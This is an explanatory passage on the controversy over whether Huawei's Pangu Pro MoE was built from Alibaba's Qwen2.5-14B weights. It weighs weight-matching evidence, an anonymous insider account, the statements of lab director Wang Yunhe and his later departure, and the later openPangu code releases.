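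Similar training data could be an innocent explanation, since Huawei and Alibaba presumably trained on many of the same web pages, and Huawei might also have used text written by Qwen. Zhang tested this with four models of 291 million parameters, combining two sets of random starting weights with two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when trained on different data, while those that shared only their data did not. The experiment was tiny compared with Pangu, using at most 12 billion tokens per model, but it supports the idea that MDIR detects shared starting weights rather than shared training data.

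It also raises the possibility that Huawei and Alibaba happened to start from the same random numbers. Developers often use simple seeds for their random number generators, which makes such a coincidence more likely. But it is a poor explanation because the models use different tokenizers. The same token usually has a different position in each vocabulary, so even identical random matrices would have given it different starting values in the two models. The coincidence should therefore not produce a match across 101,486 shared tokens.

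The Pangu plots suggest that the channels matched one to one but in a different order, which would be more damaging to Huawei if it holds up. When a developer simply continues training a model, the channels stay in their original order, and a plot of U shows a diagonal line. Zhang describes the Pangu plots as barely visible red dots on a nearly white background, and classes the case as "comprehensive obfuscation". Training alone would not do this, so somebody would have had to reorder the channels, either deliberately or as a side effect of some conversion. Zhang does not establish which, and the finding of shared weights does not depend on it.

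MDIR also does not show which model came first, because swapping the two gives the same result. But Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE appeared, so the order is known. A more serious limit is that the match does not show which weights Huawei started from. It could have used Qwen2.5-14B itself, someone's fine-tuned version of it, or an earlier Pangu model that already contained Qwen's weights. The denial would be false in the first two cases and misleading at best in the third.

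The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one researcher. Later work on model lineage has mostly not tested the pair. Chen and colleagues did not include Pangu in any of their comparisons. *TokenPrint* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-14B as a possible parent in its ancestry tests, but its main pool contains no Pangu model and nothing above 32 billion parameters. The 2026 version of the MDIR paper, by Zhang and Goldstein, lists Pangu Pro MoE as "of unclear origin". This label is more cautious than the wording of August 2025, but it is not a new measurement and does not retract the earlier one. Zhang says that each comparison takes less than an hour on a single PC, so the result would be easy to replicate.

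## How the statement was received

The first journalists to cover the dispute had little more than HonestAGI's paper and a few paragraphs from Huawei, because Ruichong Zhang did not publish the channel-matching test until a month after the denial. Reuters reported the accusation and the denial without taking a side, and described wide discussion in AI circles and the Chinese technology press. Bloomberg treated the rebuttal itself as news because the lab so rarely issues one. Zhang Yushuo wrote in Yicai that the affair had drawn attention to the integrity of Chinese model development, especially the line between legitimate open-source collaboration and infringement. That framing suited Huawei, whose statement was strongest on open-source code and licences.

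Developers argued more about the method behind the allegation. According to zhangxinyue, some commenters on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, objected that standard deviations could not establish that one model came from another. AI teams at several large Chinese technology companies followed the case closely.

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and zhangxinyue wrote on 7 July that it had still said nothing. Yicai and the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES revisited the dispute in 2026, and neither mentioned a reply from Alibaba or the Qwen team, though they may have missed a comment from an engineer. Alibaba's silence is poor evidence for either side. The Apache licence allowed Huawei to use Qwen's weights, so Alibaba could complain only about missing notices if Huawei had used them, and it had little reason to defend a competitor if Huawei had not.

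The headlines soon became less precise. Yicai's headline said that Huawei "refutes" the accusations, which strictly means disproving them, but the article reported only a denial. *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal*, by Liang and Li, instead presented the accusations as fact in its headline on Tuesday 8 July. The "whistleblower" had anonymously written a text that appeared on GitHub two days earlier.

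### The anonymous insider account

The text appeared in a repository named "true-story-of-pangu", under the account hw-whistleblower. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* dates it to Sunday 6 July, the day after the laboratory's statement. A forum copy of the Chinese text, *盘古之殇* (2025), was posted at 15:46 that day. 羊城晚报 dates the text before the statement, which is probably a mistake.

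The author claimed that they worked on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab and were about to resign. Neither these claims nor the rest of the account has been publicly confirmed. The author discussed several models but did not claim that Huawei had copied all of them.

| Model | Origin, according to the anonymous author | What could test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu 135B, second version | Further training of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, with added layers and wider feed-forward blocks | The model's weights |
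| Pangu 135B, third version (Pangu Ultra) | Training from scratch on Ascend | Early checkpoints or training records |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Further training of Qwen2.5-14B | The weights that Huawei released |
| One of two 718B mixture-of-experts models | Further training of DeepSeek-V3 | The weights of that particular version |

The author wrote that the team behind Pangu Pro MoE had given colleagues a different account, saying that it had enlarged an in-house model with 7 billion parameters. The author thought that even this account contradicted Huawei's technical report. The author also alleged that the team had trained the model on deliberately bad data to hide its origin, and that the further training used enough computation to have trained a comparable model from scratch.

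The author's claim about computation fits Huawei's report, but an honest training run would fit it too. The alleged parent model, Qwen2.5-14B, fits Ruichong Zhang's later result, but HonestAGI had already named it, so the author needed no inside knowledge to repeat it. The author mentioned several ways of hiding the copying but did not describe changing the order of the channels, which Zhang also reported.

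Some of the background is better supported. The author complained that early Pangu models wasted computation by spending a whole token on every Chinese character, digit or space. Thirteen months later, in LatePost's *对谈华为前大模型负责人王云鹤* (2026), Wang Yunhe, the laboratory's former director, recalled that Pangu had once treated each Chinese character as a token. Wang also confirmed that Huawei had let its own employees test Pangu, another detail in the anonymous text. This makes it more likely that the author had worked on Pangu or knew someone who had. But a real employee could still be wrong about where another team's weights came from, and the author admitted that some of the account came from colleagues.

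The author offered no internal documents, citing fear of being identified, and claimed to lack the skill for a detailed technical analysis. One of the more specific allegations is that code for the second 135B model still contained Qwen's class names, the labels programmers give to parts of a program. If true, this would be easy to show with the original files. It would still be weaker evidence than the weights, for the same reason that the Qwen copyright line in Pangu Pro MoE is.

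On the 718B allegation, Wang told LatePost that Huawei had released a model of that size in July 2025, so outsiders could compare it with DeepSeek-V3. But the anonymous author described two such models, one of them trained from scratch, so a negative result for the released model would not rule out copying in the other.

The author supported the laboratory on one point, writing that Huawei did train its large models mainly on Ascend chips. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would have had little reason to include this.

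Huawei declined to comment on the account, according to Inside Telecom, and the account's author did not answer questions from the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.

### Wang's reply on the internal network

Wang, who had become the laboratory's director in March 2025, answered the criticism on Huawei's internal network. The earliest public reports seem to date from 4 June 2026, nearly a year later. Yicai's version, *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (Li, 2026), reports that Wang said "at the time" that Pangu "was not developed entirely from scratch". Wang added that all its open-source components came from public communities, in line with the relevant rules, and infringed nobody's intellectual property.

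快科技 published nearly the same sentence in Chinese that day. The two reports probably share a source, so they don't count as two confirmations. Li's report is the better source because Yicai had covered the dispute since July 2025. But neither report reproduces Wang's post, and a paraphrase is weak evidence of what "not from scratch" meant.

The word "components" in the internal reply most likely referred to code and design. The rest of the reply is about open-source components and their licences, and the laboratory's public statement dealt with borrowed code in the same terms. In the LatePost interview, Wang used "key components" to mean things like the tokenizer, the number of layers, the method of encoding word order and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). Wang said the team had first brought these into line with industry practice and then improved them.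 If the internal reply used "components" in the same way, it does not conflict with the statement.

Wang may instead have meant that new Pangu models started from older ones, which the statement did not rule out either.

Wang's reply would contradict the denial of incremental training if the "open-source components" included another company's weights. Developers often call downloadable weights open source, and Huawei could have obtained Qwen2.5-14B from a public site under its licence. But nothing in either report requires this reading, and both refer to "the Pangu model" in general, not to Pangu Pro MoE, so the reply is not an admission that Huawei used another company's weights.

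Wang told LatePost about another proposal, to turn mature dense models into coarse-grained mixture-of-experts models and accept slower inference for better results. Colleagues did not agree on it. The proposal was a form of upcycling, so the laboratory's leadership evidently knew the technique. But Wang did not say whose dense models it would use, and it doesn't sound much like Pangu Pro MoE, which has many small experts and emphasizes fast inference.

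### Wang's departure and the relaunch of Pangu

The dispute returned to the news when Wang left Huawei. Wang appeared as project leader at an event on 20 March 2026 announcing that Huawei would open-source Pangu, and confirmed the resignation on 28 March. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* retold the accusation, the denial and the anonymous allegations, but reported no new evidence about the model.

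Reports disagree about why Wang left. 证券时报's *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元* relays an industry view that the main reasons were disagreement over technical direction and Wang's own career plans. LatePost's introduction attributes the departure to the controversy. Neither cites Huawei for its explanation. Wang resigned more than eight months after the denial, and Huawei had reorganised its AI work in the meantime, so the timing is not a good reason to connect the resignation with the origin of the weights.

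LatePost reports that the controversy made early fundraising harder for Wang's new company, Jiyuan Lvdong, which makes software that sends each step of a task to a suitable AI model. The company's investors told LatePost that they had looked into the matter carefully and found no problem with Wang. They had a financial reason to be careful, but they also had an interest in defending a founder they had just backed, and LatePost does not say what they examined. By June the company had a reported valuation of $100 million, so the affair had not shut Wang out of the industry.

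The dispute's effect on Pangu is hard to separate from the model's other troubles. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit*, from June 2026, argues that the accusations damaged the brand and raised doubts about Huawei's ability to develop foundation models. That is plausible, but the article gives no download figures, customer losses or survey results to support it. It also says Pangu began losing visibility in late 2022, well before the dispute, as competitors such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek gained ground. The article dates the plagiarism controversy to 2024, before Pangu Pro MoE existed, which makes its account of cause and effect less reliable.

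In August 2025 Huawei Cloud merged the departments responsible for Pangu into others, according to 证券时报. Huawei denied that it was abolishing Pangu and said that it would invest more. Shortly before the national holiday in October, it gave responsibility for the model to Richard Yu, who runs its consumer devices business. At Huawei's developer conference on 12 June 2026, Yu conceded that Pangu had not done well after its early start, for "various reasons", according to Wallstreetcn's *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了* (2026). The article mentions the July 2025 controversy but does not quote Yu on it. His admission was about the model's performance, and reading it as an admission of copying would be hard to justify.

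The 2026 accounts from Yicai and DIGITIMES mention no official investigation, lawsuit, retraction or later Huawei statement on the origin of Pangu Pro MoE. The lack of a reported lawsuit isn't very surprising, and it is weak evidence of who was right. The licence left Alibaba, the obvious claimant, with a narrow case, and Huawei would have had trouble suing HonestAGI because nobody had established who was behind it.

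### The openPangu training code

At the June conference Yu also announced openPangu 2.0 and promised to release more than companies usually do. Guancha's *余承东再次负责华为盘古大模型* (2026) lists seven components, which Huawei planned to publish in stages from 30 June. Four are usual in an open release: the model's architecture, weights, technical report and inference code. The other three were code for pretraining, code for later training, and the low-level operations that run training and inference on Ascend chips.

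Huawei released the training code in September. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) describes one project for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, and another for reinforcement learning. This made openPangu-2.0 more open than Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei had released with inference code.

Even so, the new code can't show how Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE. It belongs to a different family of models, released a year later under different leadership. Training code can usually start from either random weights or a saved model, so an outsider would need to know which one a particular run used.

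The anonymous account's author alleged that the DeepSeek-based run loaded its starting weights from a directory still named after DeepSeek-V3. Such a detail would be in the run's settings or logs, but not normally in code prepared for the public. Yu's seven components did not include logs or early checkpoints, even for openPangu 2.0. Huawei has kept adding to the series, and a NetEase headline from 17 November 2026 announced another open Pangu model on Huawei Cloud.
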